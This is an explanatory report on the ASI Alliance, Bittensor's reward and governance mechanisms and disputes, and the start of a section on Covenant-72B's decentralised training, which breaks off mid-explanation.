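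OCEAN holders had even less say. They had not voted on joining the alliance, and in its letter the alliance asked Ocean to identify any community vote that had authorised converting the treasury. When the board suspended the bridge, it also shut out people who had no part in the dispute. About 270 million OCEAN remained at 37,334 addresses. At the agreed rate, those tokens would have converted to roughly 117 million FET.

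The board was considering whether to let the "ASI Community" decide what to do with 110 million FET still set aside for conversions, including whether to burn (permanently destroy) them. If FET holders decided, they could vote to make their own tokens scarcer at the expense of people waiting to convert. In September 2026, Coin Bureau still described the bridge as suspended. It also reported that OCEAN no longer had any intended role in governance, and that Ocean's foundation could change some of the platform's fees.

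Holders could sell, but only at the price left after the bad news. They could also sue, which is expensive. Sheikh said he would personally fund a class action, so the holders' main remedy depended partly on one of the founders they were supposed to be able to hold to account.

There is still a reasonable case for the separate treasuries. SingularityNET and Fetch.ai kept their staff and money when Ocean left, and a full merger would have put everything under one council. The arrangement stopped any single founder from controlling the alliance, but it divided power among the founding organisations and gave token holders very little of it.

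### What the alliance has built

The ASI Alliance had described Ocean as the provider of its "data backbone". When Ocean left, the alliance said its core technology would be unaffected. If that was true, the projects had probably not integrated their systems deeply.

CUDOS, which joined in September 2024, supplied the computing. The alliance also offers ASI:One, a language model service that developers can connect to their own programs. The alliance's most developed product is probably Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for running and finding agents. Anyone can register an agent there and charge for its work. Customers can pay in FET, in a dollar stablecoin, or through Stripe, an ordinary online payment company.

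Dey and Viradecha examined Agentverse in early 2026 and counted more than 36,000 registered agents, using another researcher's figures. Hayes reports that Fetch.ai has claimed 2.7 to 3 million, a total that may include simple marketplace listings. Neither number measures how many agents do useful work, because a developer can register an agent in an afternoon and never return to it.

The researchers also checked 204 documented endpoints, the addresses where other programs send requests. They found that 29 worked fully with a standard access key and 15 needed further credentials or settings. Many of the newer ones returned "not found" errors. The researchers still considered Agentverse one of the most complete platforms of its kind, and compared it to Amazon's cloud business in 2006, which then offered only a few basic services.

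Some of the missing features matter for safety. Agentverse stored passwords and other secrets by account rather than by agent, so a developer with several agents could not properly isolate them from one another. It kept only recent activity logs, which would make it hard to reconstruct what an agent had done weeks earlier. Developers can upload their agents to run on Agentverse's own machines, so whoever operates those machines can presumably switch off many agents, even if thousands of people own them.

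Ocean has continued to build on its own. When Coin Bureau checked on 24 September 2026, Ocean's data market showed 32 assets and 14 orders. Its newer computing network, which opened in beta that March, had processed about 16,200 jobs and earned roughly $36,500 from jobs and other services. Coin Bureau earns commissions from some of its links, but these counts come from Ocean's own displays and are unfavorable to Ocean.

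ASI:Chain, the blockchain meant to connect the alliance's AI systems, was still unfinished in mid-2026. Dey and Viradecha reported that it had reached the public test stage by the second quarter and that the full launch was planned for late in the year, but Hayes placed it at the earlier developer stage at the end of July.

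## Bittensor: paying for AI work by stake-weighted scores

Sellers on SingularityNET earn money only when a customer pays them, but people who do AI work on Bittensor earn newly created tokens whether or not anyone has bought the result. Other participants score the work, and those with more stake have more influence over who gets paid.

Bittensor is also much bigger than SingularityNET. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* put the market value of its main token, TAO, at $2.4 billion in May 2026, the most for any AI-focused token. Gaspar works for the cryptocurrency firm FalconX and owns SubnetStats, which tracks Bittensor, so he gains if interest in the network grows, as his report discloses.

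### Owners, miners, validators and delegators

Bittensor has up to 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. A subnet's owner defines the task and the method of judging it. Miners do the work on their own machines, and validators score them. Delegators stake tokens behind a validator and share its earnings, minus the validator's commission. The blockchain records who takes part, combines the scores and pays everyone.

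Anyone can register as a miner for a fee, but a subnet normally has room for only 256 participants. Once it is full, each newcomer displaces the lowest-ranked participant whose grace period has run out. Validators' stakes must be among the largest on the subnet, usually the top 128.

Each subnet pays in its own token, called alpha. By default, 18% of new alpha goes to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and the people who stake behind them. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change this split once a week, according to Bittensor's *Releases*. They can take up to 33%, must leave at least 33% for miners, and can give validators no more than 50%.

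### From a football match to a payment

Score, subnet 44, turns video into data. According to TAO Daily's *A Sneak Peek Into Yuma’s Latest “State of Bittensor” Report*, it can process a full football match in about two minutes with 94% accuracy, for roughly $10. The figures come from Yuma, which runs investment funds that hold subnet tokens.

Suppose a club wants to know where every player was throughout a match. Miners run their vision models on the footage and return the players' positions. A validator tests the miners by sending them clips for which it already has reliable answers. A miner that confuses two players gets a lower score than one that follows both correctly. The validator submits its scores to the blockchain, which combines them with the other validators' scores every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes.

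A subnet of this age creates one alpha per block for its participants, or 360 per round. Under the default split, miners share 147.6 of them, and a miner with 5% of the combined score receives 7.38. The miner can sell these for TAO. A snapshot in Bittensor's *Emissions* lists an alpha price of 0.0566 TAO for Targon, another subnet. At that price, the miner's 7.38 alpha would sell for about 0.42 TAO. Bittensor's *V441 Upgrade* implies that one TAO was worth about $188 in July 2026, so the payment would be worth roughly $79.

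The club's $10 does not affect this calculation. It goes to whoever sells the service, and the miner would earn the same amount of alpha if no club had bought anything. Bittensor can cut off a subnet's supply of new TAO but, like SingularityNET, it cannot switch off the models.

### How scores become pay

The formula that combines the scores is called Yuma Consensus, and it shares its name with the investment company. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains why a simple average would not work. A network that pays people to store files can check that the files are there, but nobody has an equally reliable test for the quality of a written answer. Honest validators will sometimes disagree about quality, so dishonest ones can pass off favouritism as a difference of opinion.

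Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. For each miner, the blockchain then finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake met or exceeded. It reduces any higher score to that level, a step Bittensor calls clipping.

Let s(i) be validator i's share of the stake and w(i,j) the score it gives miner j. The ceiling c(j) is the largest number for which the validators with w(i,j) ≥ c(j) together hold at least half the stake. Miner j's total is the sum, over all validators, of s(i) × min(w(i,j), c(j)). Its share of the miners' pay is its total divided by the sum of all miners' totals.

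With three validators and three miners, the calculation looks like this:

| | Stake | Miner A | Miner B | Miner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First validator's scores | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second validator's scores | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Third validator's scores | 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ceiling | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total after clipping | | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 56% | 44% | 0% |

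Validators with 70% of the stake support a score of 0.5 for A, but only the second validator, with 30%, supports 0.6, so A's ceiling is 0.5. For B, validators with 70% of the stake support 0.4, but those supporting 0.5 hold only 40%, so B's ceiling is 0.4. Only the third validator supports a score above zero for C, so C's ceiling is zero. A's total is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and B's is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

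Without clipping, C would have received 30% of the pay. Any validator could then run its own miner, give it a perfect score and collect a share of the rewards equal to its share of the stake, without doing useful work.

If the third validator instead holds 60% of the stake and the other two hold 40% between them, no score above zero for A or B has the support of half the stake, so both drop to zero. C's score of 1 has 60% behind it, so it stands, and C receives the whole reward however good the work of A and B is. The result is the same whether the third validator owns miner C or is the only one to have noticed that A and B were cheating.

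### Bonds and copied scores

Validators earn rewards through bonds. A bond is a validator's claim on the rewards validators receive for a particular miner's success. Its size depends on how much of the miner's clipped total came from that validator. In the first example, the first validator supplied 0.20 of A's 0.35, or 57%, and the same share of B's total. Once bonds have settled, it earns 57% of the validators' rewards, the second validator earns 43% and the third earns nothing. When the third validator has 60% of the stake, it earns all the validators' rewards.

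Bonds change gradually. In each round, 10% of a bond comes from the latest scores and 90% from its previous value. Suppose validators with 55% of the stake recognise a good new miner, and validators with the other 45% give it the same scores later. The later group's combined bond starts at 4.5% and takes about seven rounds, or eight hours, to get halfway to 45%. The early group collects the difference, so validators have a reason to look for good new miners.

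This works less well for a small validator. Under the default settings, clipping applies to bonds too. If a validator with 10% of the stake is the first to find a good miner, it builds no bond with that miner until the validators backing the miner together hold half the stake. Subnet owners can soften this rule.

A validator can also agree with the majority by copying it, reading the scores others have published and submitting something close to their median. This saves the cost of testing miners, and the validator could pass some of the saving on to delegators as a lower commission, which would attract more stake. If too many validators did this, hardly anyone would still be testing the miners' work.

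Bittensor's main defence against score copying is commit-reveal. Validators submit encrypted scores that nobody can read until a set time has passed, so a copier has only old scores to use. Old scores are a poor guide if the ranking of miners changes often, but copying still works if the same miners stay on top for weeks. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* recommends combining commit-reveal with bonds that adjust at a variable speed, so that validators can quickly build bonds with good new miners.

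### Agreement and quality

Yuma Consensus protects the network from a dishonest minority, on the assumption that honest participants hold most of the stake. Even then, the protection has limits. In Bittensor's simulations with 512 participants, 64 of them validators, honest participants with 70% of the stake kept their share over time only if their miners produced more than about 75% of the useful work. Otherwise the dishonest group's share could grow.

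Honest validators can also agree on a bad test. Suppose they all judge summaries with a program that gives longer ones higher scores. Miners will learn to write long summaries, and clipping will change nothing, because the validators' scores agree and the formula has no access to the summaries themselves. A validator that used a better test would disagree with the rest and lose income.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, looked for a link between performance and pay in data from 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, another token-based AI project. Miners' pay correlated with their stake at 0.50 to 0.80, but with their "trust" score at only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun concluded the network rewarded performance only weakly.

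However, the trust score measured how much of a miner's score remained after clipping, so it was a measure of agreement. Bittensor has since stopped calculating it. The study is good evidence that pay followed stake during those two years, but not of how good the miners' work was.

A planned alternative, Null Consensus, would drop the search for agreement among validators. On subnets that chose it, the validator with the most stake would determine what miners earn, and validators would earn in proportion to their stake. This would remove the penalty for disagreeing with the majority, but every miner's pay would depend on one validator's judgement. In November 2026, Bittensor still listed Null Consensus as upcoming.

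### A market in place of a committee

Scores determine how rewards are divided within a subnet. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets. According to Gaspar, a far smaller group effectively decided, because votes were weighted by stake. The validators were also supposed to understand the work of every subnet, even as the number of subnets grew and each did a different kind of work.

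An upgrade called dynamic TAO replaced the vote with a market on 13 February 2025. It gave each subnet its own alpha token and a pool in which people can exchange alpha for TAO. Holders now stake on a subnet by buying its alpha. Originally, the subnets with the highest alpha prices received the most new TAO.

The pool sets the price automatically by keeping the product of its two reserves constant. Suppose it contains 1,000 TAO and 10,000 alpha, so one alpha costs 0.1 TAO. If a holder stakes 100 TAO, the pool has 1,100 TAO and must hold about 9,091 alpha, so the holder receives the other 909. The price rises to 0.121 TAO. If the holder later sells, the price falls again.

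New TAO goes into the pools, not directly to miners. The blockchain usually adds alpha with it to keep alpha's price the same. If a subnet has reached its limit for new alpha in the pool, the blockchain uses the extra TAO to buy alpha there, which raises the price. In both cases, the pool has more TAO for miners who want to sell their earnings.

The idea is that people who risk their own money on a subnet will study it more carefully than a committee would. But most TAO holders have avoided choosing a subnet. Gaspar reported that on 1 May 2026 they had staked only 21.3% of all TAO on particular subnets. Another 49.6% was on "root", which pays a return from all the subnets without making the holder pick one. During the preceding week, only nine subnets had more than 1,000 traders.

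A high alpha price doesn't prove that a subnet does useful work either, because someone might buy alpha for the yield without caring what the subnet does. Many of the ten highest-priced subnets paid stakers yields above 40% a year, mostly in newly created alpha.

### The halving and a year of new rules

TAO has a maximum supply of 21 million, like Bitcoin, and the rate at which the blockchain creates it halves at set points. The first halving, on 15 December 2025 (Weiss, 2025), cut new TAO from 7,200 a day to 3,600. The next will come when the total issued reaches 15.75 million, which is more than three years away at the current rate.

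The halving reduced the TAO and alpha going into the pools, but it did not immediately cut miners' pay, because participants continued to receive the same number of alpha tokens. With less TAO going into the pools, though, the price at which miners sold their alpha had less support. Alpha tokens have their own halvings, the first of which could come in 2027.

The method of dividing new TAO among subnets changed much more often:

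| From | What determined a subnet's share of new TAO |
|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Votes of the 64 largest validators |
| February 2025 | Average price of its alpha |
| November 2025 | Net amount of TAO that stakers moved into it |
| June 2026 | Average price again, with a penalty for withholding miners' pay |
| July 2026 | The same, with much less for subnets below a moving threshold |

Under the price rule, a subnet that had been popular could keep a large share of new TAO even while its stakers were leaving. The November 2025 rule, Taoflow, was meant to prevent this by requiring more money to come into a subnet than go out.

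Subnet owners soon adapted to the rule, which was supposed to favour useful subnets. Some of the largest spent most or all of their revenue on buying their own alpha, which counted as money coming in. Others paid miners less, because miners tend to sell what they earn and those sales counted as money going out. According to Gaspar, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of their miners' rewards on 16 April 2026.

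In June 2026 Bittensor went back to using prices and added a penalty for withholding miners' pay. Withholding half of that pay now halves a subnet's weight in the calculation. According to TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet*, the first version of the new formula also favoured younger subnets. Bittensor removed that part within weeks. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, described it as a structural disadvantage for older subnets.

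Subnets kept burning miners' pay despite the penalty. Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* found that on 27 July 2026, 35 subnets burned all of their miners' pay, and the network average was about 43%. Subnets can have innocent reasons for burning pay, such as a shortage of good miners. Yanez, a subnet that makes data for detecting fraud, cut its burn rate for one group of miners from 85% to 65% and went from one top miner to roughly 100, according to TAO Daily's *Yanez (SN54) Lifts the Hood on Revenue, Buybacks, Big Clients*.

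The July threshold also addressed the problem of unused subnets collecting new TAO, which made people willing to pay a lot to own one. Anyone could start a subnet without permission, but Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) put the going rate for a place on the network at about 1,300 TAO, or nearly $250,000, and said that most new teams had gone into debt to pay it.

Bittensor set the threshold at about the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet. If s is a subnet's share and t is the threshold, the new rule multiplies s by s³ / (s³ + t³). A subnet at the threshold keeps half its share, one at twice the threshold keeps 89%, and one at half the threshold keeps 11%. The blockchain then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In Bittensor's model of the change, the top eight subnets' share of new TAO rose from 32.8% to 52.7%, while the share of the 94 subnets below the threshold fell from 38.4% to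 12.5%.

A place on the network should therefore become cheaper, but a new subnet will earn very little until enough holders buy its alpha. That favours teams that are good at attracting investors, and these may not be the teams with the best AI.

### What subnets sell

Besides football data, subnets offer coding agents, forecasts, rented computing power and data for training other systems. On Ridges, participants compete to produce the best coding agent. Yuma says these agents are approaching the best commercial assistants at a much lower cost. On one kind of subnet that rents out graphics processors, miners must post a deposit for each machine before validators will score them.

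Yuma has a lot to gain from good news about Bittensor. It has $200 million staked on the network, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, and its owner, Digital Currency Group, was founded by Barry Silbert, one of Bittensor's most prominent backers.

Bittensor's revenue from outside customers is hard to measure. Gaspar gives a figure of $17 million a year, but this consists of fees that participants in the network pay to register subnets and make transactions, so it is a poor guide to what customers spend on AI services. He also reports that several subnets were on course for more than $1 million a year each, but there is no reliable total for all the subnets.

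New TAO is worth far more than that. At July 2026 prices, the 3,600 TAO issued each day come to nearly $250 million a year. Twenty subnets with $1 million each in annual sales would together bring in about 8% of that amount. TAO holders bear the cost through dilution, since a year of new tokens adds about 12% to the number issued so far.

Bittensor's supporters answer that investors also pay for the losses of ordinary AI start-ups, and that generous rewards attract good miners from around the world. The comparison is fair for a young project, but a start-up's investors can usually see its sales and decide whether to put in more money. Bittensor creates new TAO every 12 seconds without anyone having to make that decision. The halvings also limit the subsidy, so eventually customers will have to pay for more of the work, or the price of TAO will have to keep rising to make up for the smaller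 number of new tokens.

Sales revenue also doesn't go directly to miners. Infinite Games' *SN6 Alpha*, a plan for a forecasting subnet, at first proposed spending all of the service's revenue on buying back the subnet's alpha. This would support the value of the tokens miners earn, but it would equally benefit holders who had done no forecasting.

### Whether subnets use one another's services

The subnets could in principle form the kind of network that SingularityNET's founders imagined. A coding agent from one subnet might run on processors rented from another and use a model trained on a third. But there is little public evidence that subnets regularly buy from one another. They share a blockchain and compete for the same supply of new TAO, but neither requires them to work together.

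Bittensor has planned a payment system called Gamma that would make such purchases easier. Subnets would publish the addresses of their services, and a buyer would burn some of a subnet's alpha to get credits priced in dollars. The buyer could authorise another account to spend the credits up to a daily limit. An AI agent on one subnet could then pay for a service on another without a person approving each purchase, much as a program can with a SingularityNET payment channel. In November 2026 Gamma was still on Bittensor's list of upcoming releases.

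## Who controls Bittensor: measurements and disputes

Validators with more stake have more influence over who gets paid on Bittensor, so control depends heavily on how stake is distributed. Lui and Sun measured this distribution using 6.66 million daily records from all 64 subnets that existed at the time. Each record gives one wallet's stake, earnings and performance score on one subnet. The data cover 121,567 wallets and end on 12 February 2025, the day before dynamic TAO launched.

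### How concentrated the stake was

On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. They held less than half on only three subnets. Rewards were more evenly spread, with the top 1% taking a median of 24%.

Lui and Sun also calculated two standard indices. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to 1, where one holder has everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of all holders' shares, so four holders with 25% each give 0.25 and a single holder gives 1.

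The average Gini coefficient for stake was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, partly because most of the wallets belong to miners, who can do their work with very little stake. The HHI on the median subnet was much lower, at 0.09, roughly what 11 equal holders would produce. Under the American antitrust cut-offs that Lui and Sun quote, anything below 0.15 is unconcentrated. So no single wallet controlled the typical subnet, but a small group of wallets could control it together.

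On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, enough to decide what every miner earned. These percentages are a bit hard to interpret because the totals must include wallets that came and went. Some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, although a subnet normally has room for only 256 participants at once. In a comparison using daily, weekly and monthly snapshots, around 1% to 2% of wallets held a majority of the stake, which would be three to five wallets on a full subnet.

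Concentration, measured by the HHI, was lower on subnets with more wallets (a correlation of −0.67) and on older subnets (−0.59). It levelled off after about six months.

The results count wallets rather than people, which could bias them in either direction. One person can own many wallets, which would make real control more concentrated than measured. A validator's stake can also come from thousands of delegators, so ownership may have been broader than measured, although the validator still submits the scores. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, which holds tokens for its customers, was the second-largest validator on root in April 2026, according to Gaspar.

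Miners' pay followed their stake more closely than their trust scores, which measured agreement rather than quality. Lui and Sun write that a miner's stake drives its earnings, but the formula in their appendix calculates miners' pay from the validators' stake and scores, not from the miner's stake. Miners who earned well for months could have built up more stake, which would produce the same correlation. For validators, whose stake does enter the formula, the correlation with pay was higher still, at 0.80 to 0.95.

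Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which might benefit if Bittensor looked bad, but the records come from a public source, so other researchers can check the results.

### A cap on large stakes

Lui and Sun proposed capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile. On a subnet with 100 wallets, the cap would be roughly the 12th-largest stake. If that stake were 1,000 TAO, a wallet with 50,000 TAO would also count as having 1,000. When they applied the cap to past data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. Gentler methods, such as counting the logarithm of each stake, only doubled or tripled that share.

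The test assumed that holders would not react. Someone with 50,000 TAO could divide it among 50 wallets and regain their old influence, a weakness that quadratic voting shares. Registration fees and the limited number of places on a subnet would make this more expensive on Bittensor, but a large holder can probably afford it.

The paper also tested paying miners more for high trust scores. The strongest version raised the correlation between trust and pay by 0.36 and nearly eliminated the link between stake and pay, but it would have rewarded miners for pleasing the majority of validators.

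Figures since dynamic TAO are less complete. Gaspar reported in May 2026 that on many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the alpha in circulation. On more than a third of subnets, the top 20 holders accounted for much of the week's trading. Ownership was still concentrated, but Lui and Sun used a different measure, so we can't compare the two to determine whether concentration has risen or fallen.

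### Who can change the code

Changing the rules of the whole Bittensor network requires sudo, a set of administrator rights that includes replacing the blockchain's software. A majority of the stake on one subnet does not give anyone these rights. Three people known as the triumvirate have held the sudo keys since early in the network's history, and any two of them can act together. They were appointed by the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. In its developer documentation, Bittensor calls this a "centralized model" that helped get the network started and now has to be replaced.

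Large validators once had a formal check on the triumvirate. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a senate of the validators with the most stake behind them, which had to approve each proposal by a majority. The developers later removed the senate from the software. As of mid-2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance*, there was no voting on the blockchain. Stakeholders therefore had less formal say than in December 2024.

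Outsiders can inspect an upgrade but cannot vote against it. RaoFoundation, the GitHub account that publishes the blockchain's code, said in a July 2026 release note that an upgrade gets two approvals, one from an automated system and one from the triumvirate. Anyone can build the software from the published code and compare the result with the upgrade byte for byte, which makes it harder to hide a change.

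The three key holders' independence from one another is disputed. In April 2026 a website called Tao Papers published what it said were internal documents and blockchain evidence from whistleblowers. According to the crypto news outlet Unchained (2026), the site claims that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure controlled by Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, who also provided the first signature. The other two signers allegedly followed within minutes and without public discussion. The signers might have discussed the upgrades privately beforehand, and it would be normal for a lead developer to propose most of them. Still, if the count is right, the requirement for a second signature has rarely been a visible check on Steeves.

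### The halt of July 2024

The foundation has also stopped the whole blockchain. In May 2024 someone uploaded a malicious version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public site where programmers download code. When people who had installed it carried out certain operations, such as staking or transferring tokens, it stole their private keys.

The thief began emptying wallets at 7:06 p.m. UTC on 2 July. The foundation noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes later, and at 7:41 it put the computers that maintain the blockchain behind a firewall, which halted all transactions. By then the thief had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reported that no transactions had gone through for around 35 hours. The foundation intended to reopen the network gradually after reviewing its code.

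The halt probably saved some users' money, since the foundation had no way to take back stolen keys. It also froze the tokens of users who had never installed the bad software. A vote would have been far too slow, but the episode showed that one organisation could turn off the network in about half an hour. Bittensor isn't unusual in this respect. Protos' *‘Decentralized’ AI network Bittensor halted in response to $8M hack* compared the decision to the 2022 pause of BNB Chain, another blockchain, after a $600 million theft.

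The foundation could stop the chain because it controlled access to those computers, a power separate from the triumvirate's keys. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports a plan to spread the machines among several organisations within six months. The likely method was nominated proof of stake, under which token holders use their stake to back the operators they trust. Unless the machines were spread out, the foundation could still halt the chain even if a democratic body replaced the triumvirate.

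### Covenant AI leaves

Covenant AI ran three of the 15 most valuable subnets: Templar for training models, Basilica for computing power, and Grail for refining models after their initial training. It had recently used Templar to train Covenant-72B, a large language model. Its founder, Sam Dare, had worked at the Opentensor Foundation.

On 9 April 2026, Dare announced that Covenant was leaving. He wrote that Steeves controlled the triumvirate, resisted giving up authority and changed the network whenever he liked. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), which takes its title from his statement, lists four specific accusations. Steeves answered them the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

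| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended new tokens for Covenant's subnets | He had no such ability and had merely sold some of his alpha | Sales could reduce a subnet's new TAO; the news reports cite no suspension order |
| He removed the team's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | Steeves admits the temporary restriction |
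| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone | He wasn't sure what this meant; Dare had retired his own channel | The news reports cite no blockchain evidence |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were small, and he had the same right to sell as anyone | The blockchain records sales but not motives |

Both men could be partly right about the tokens. Under the Taoflow rule then in force, a subnet received less new TAO when stakers took their money out. Steeves was a large investor in Covenant's subnets, so he could reduce their income by selling, with no special privilege. To Covenant, the result may have felt much like a suspension. Steeves said he sold because the subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all of their miners' pay.

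His denial was also about what he could do alone, but any two members of the triumvirate could have installed software that changed the payments. About six weeks later, Bittensor introduced a switch for this purpose.

It is unclear how much Steeves sold. He said his sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. A supporter known as Fish, who owns the Lium subnet, put them at roughly 5% of Steeves's token holdings. These are percentages of different totals, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither gives an amount.

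Fish also said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, found developers for Dare, and given Dare Templar's owner key for free. He said this to defend Steeves, but it also suggests that one of the network's most successful teams owed a lot to one person, which is close to Dare's point.

Gaspar concluded that Steeves had dispelled many of the allegations. But The Block noted that Steeves had not responded to the most important one, that he effectively controlled the triumvirate. Bittensor's documentation confirms that three foundation keys controlled the upgrades. The claim that Steeves controlled the other key holders rests mainly on Dare's word and the Tao Papers.

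Covenant's own conduct is better documented. *The Bittensor Schism* (2026), published by the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, reports two large transactions, for 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, within hours of the announcement. Covenant had sold its alpha in all three subnets for more than $10 million worth of TAO. The records described in the article don't establish whether Covenant then exchanged the TAO for dollars.

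The three subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost instantly, according to Gaspar. TAO dropped from $338 to $285 within two hours. People who had bought alpha because they believed in Covenant's work had no warning and no way to stop the sale. This is a good reason to question how Dare treated his investors, but it has little bearing on whether he was right about the triumvirate. Many who condemned his exit accepted that his concerns about governance had some merit.

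Covenant could take its staff and money when it left, but not its published work. Its code was open source, and by May other participants had begun training a much smaller model on the old Templar subnet.

### Locked tokens and takeovers

On the night of Dare's announcement, Steeves proposed making ownership of a subnet depend on locked tokens. The resulting system, Conviction, lets owners lock their alpha for a fixed period. If an owner begins to unlock it, other holders can see this and sell before the owner can. Someone else who has locked enough alpha can take over the subnet. Steeves presented the design at a public meeting on 15 April, according to macrozack's community newsletter *From crisis to conviction*.

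The idea partly revived an older plan to let alpha holders elect the team that managed a subnet. Bittensor had this plan when dynamic TAO launched, but postponed it to give the original owners more control early on.

Locking began in late May 2026, and ownership based on Conviction, a score based on locked alpha, followed in July. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported a plan to trigger takeovers at 10% Conviction on subnets more than a year old. An accounting change in August made takeovers cheaper, but Bittensor soon raised the cost again by requiring one account to reach 18% by itself.

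Conviction would have made Covenant's sudden sale harder, because an owner can't immediately sell locked tokens. Gaspar points out that owners might still sell their interest in locked tokens through private deals. Takeovers also favour wealthy holders. Where 20 to 50 holders own most of a subnet's alpha, few others could gather enough to challenge the owner.

### A switch for cutting off subnets

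While Conviction gave token holders more power over individual subnets, another reform gave more to the triumvirate. In May 2026 Steeves announced that Bittensor would start blocking new TAO for some subnets on the 26th. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*, the targets were:

- subnets that had burned all their miners' pay for a long time and had no plan to start work
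- subnets with no code whose operators used their stake to pay themselves
- dead or abandoned subnets
- subnets that exploited the Taoflow rule

People would make each decision, case by case. According to Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled*, only the holders of sudo can use the switch, and a subnet's owner can't reverse it. Miners and validators on a blocked subnet still receive alpha, but no new TAO enters the pool where they sell it, so their pay is likely to be worth less over time.

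Blocking soon became routine. *Bittensor Cleans House* reports that reviews happen every Monday, that the first published list contained more than 50 subnets, and that a subnet can be reinstated once it fixes its problems. In June, TAO Daily reported that the triumvirate could also burn the pay of miners on a subnet that was faking its work.

The case for acting was strong because TAO holders were helping to fund dozens of subnets that paid their miners almost nothing. Steeves described the switch as a stopgap until automatic rules could replace it, and TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week* says he openly acknowledged how discretionary it was. Travis Millott, a Bittensor commentator, found the criteria sensible but worried that a temporary power would quietly become permanent, according to TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters*.

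The switch could matter even more for new subnets. One page of Bittensor's documentation states that a new subnet's supply of TAO is off until the triumvirate turns it on. Another, Bittensor's *set subnet emission enabled*, states the opposite. If the first page is right, anyone can open a subnet without permission, but it gets new TAO only if two people approve.

### The voting system that has yet to arrive

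Steeves's roadmap promised fully decentralised governance by the end of 2026. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out how it would work:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The triumvirate has seven days to consider it. Two votes in favour send it forward. Two votes against, or a failure to decide in time, reject it.
3. A group of up to 32 reviewers then has between 24 hours and two days to respond. If 75% support the change, it takes effect at once, and if 51% oppose it, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

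Half of the reviewers' seats would go to the largest eligible stakeholders and half to the owners of the highest-priced subnets, with new selections every 60 days. Subnets less than 180 days old wouldn't qualify. Neither miners nor the customers who use the AI services would have seats of their own.

This would be a real improvement on three people with full administrator rights, because the triumvirate could no longer act alone. But the check is fairly weak. With all 32 seats filled, blocking a proposal would take 17 votes, so it would pass if 16 reviewers objected and the other 16 did not vote. The short review period makes missed votes more likely.

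The triumvirate would also keep a veto over every proposal, including proposals to replace its own members, which would have to go through the same process. The rule of one seat per wallet has the same weakness as Lui and Sun's data, because one person can own several wallets.

The design has made proposers less dependent on the foundation, though this is not yet so in practice. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* describes an earlier version in which the foundation controlled most of the accounts that could make proposals. Bittensor's later documentation describes the proposers as a selected group of about 20 community members.

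The governance system's launch has been delayed. A draft of Bittensor's *Governance* gave 24 June 2026 as its launch date, but according to the August version of the plan, it was still in development. Bittensor's November list of upgrades did not include it. The Opentensor Foundation also intends to dissolve, and several of its teams have already moved to other companies. Closing the foundation would not by itself change who holds the triumvirate's three keys.

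## Covenant-72B: training a large model on strangers' computers

Shortly before it left Bittensor in April 2026, Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, or weights. People who had joined over the internet without anyone's approval trained it on their own machines. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the training run as the largest of its kind so far. The model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. These tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words, and are unrelated to the tokens people trade.

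### Why training normally needs one data centre

A language model learns by predicting the next token. The chips training it process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust every weight to improve the predictions, and share their results so that all copies of the model stay identical. In an ordinary data centre, this cycle repeats several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the news site Transformer.

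The exchange would take far too long over the internet. A full set of adjustments for Covenant-72B, at 16 bits each, comes to about 145 gigabytes. A connection that uploads 110 megabits a second would need almost three hours to send it. The run had around 186,000 training steps, so the uploads alone would have taken more than 60 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) over home connections would take 5,000 years.

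Machines that drop out and participants who cheat cause trouble too, but Epoch AI considers bandwidth the bigger obstacle.

### SparseLoCo: sending less, less often

Covenant's answer to the bandwidth problem was a training method called SparseLoCo. One round works like this:

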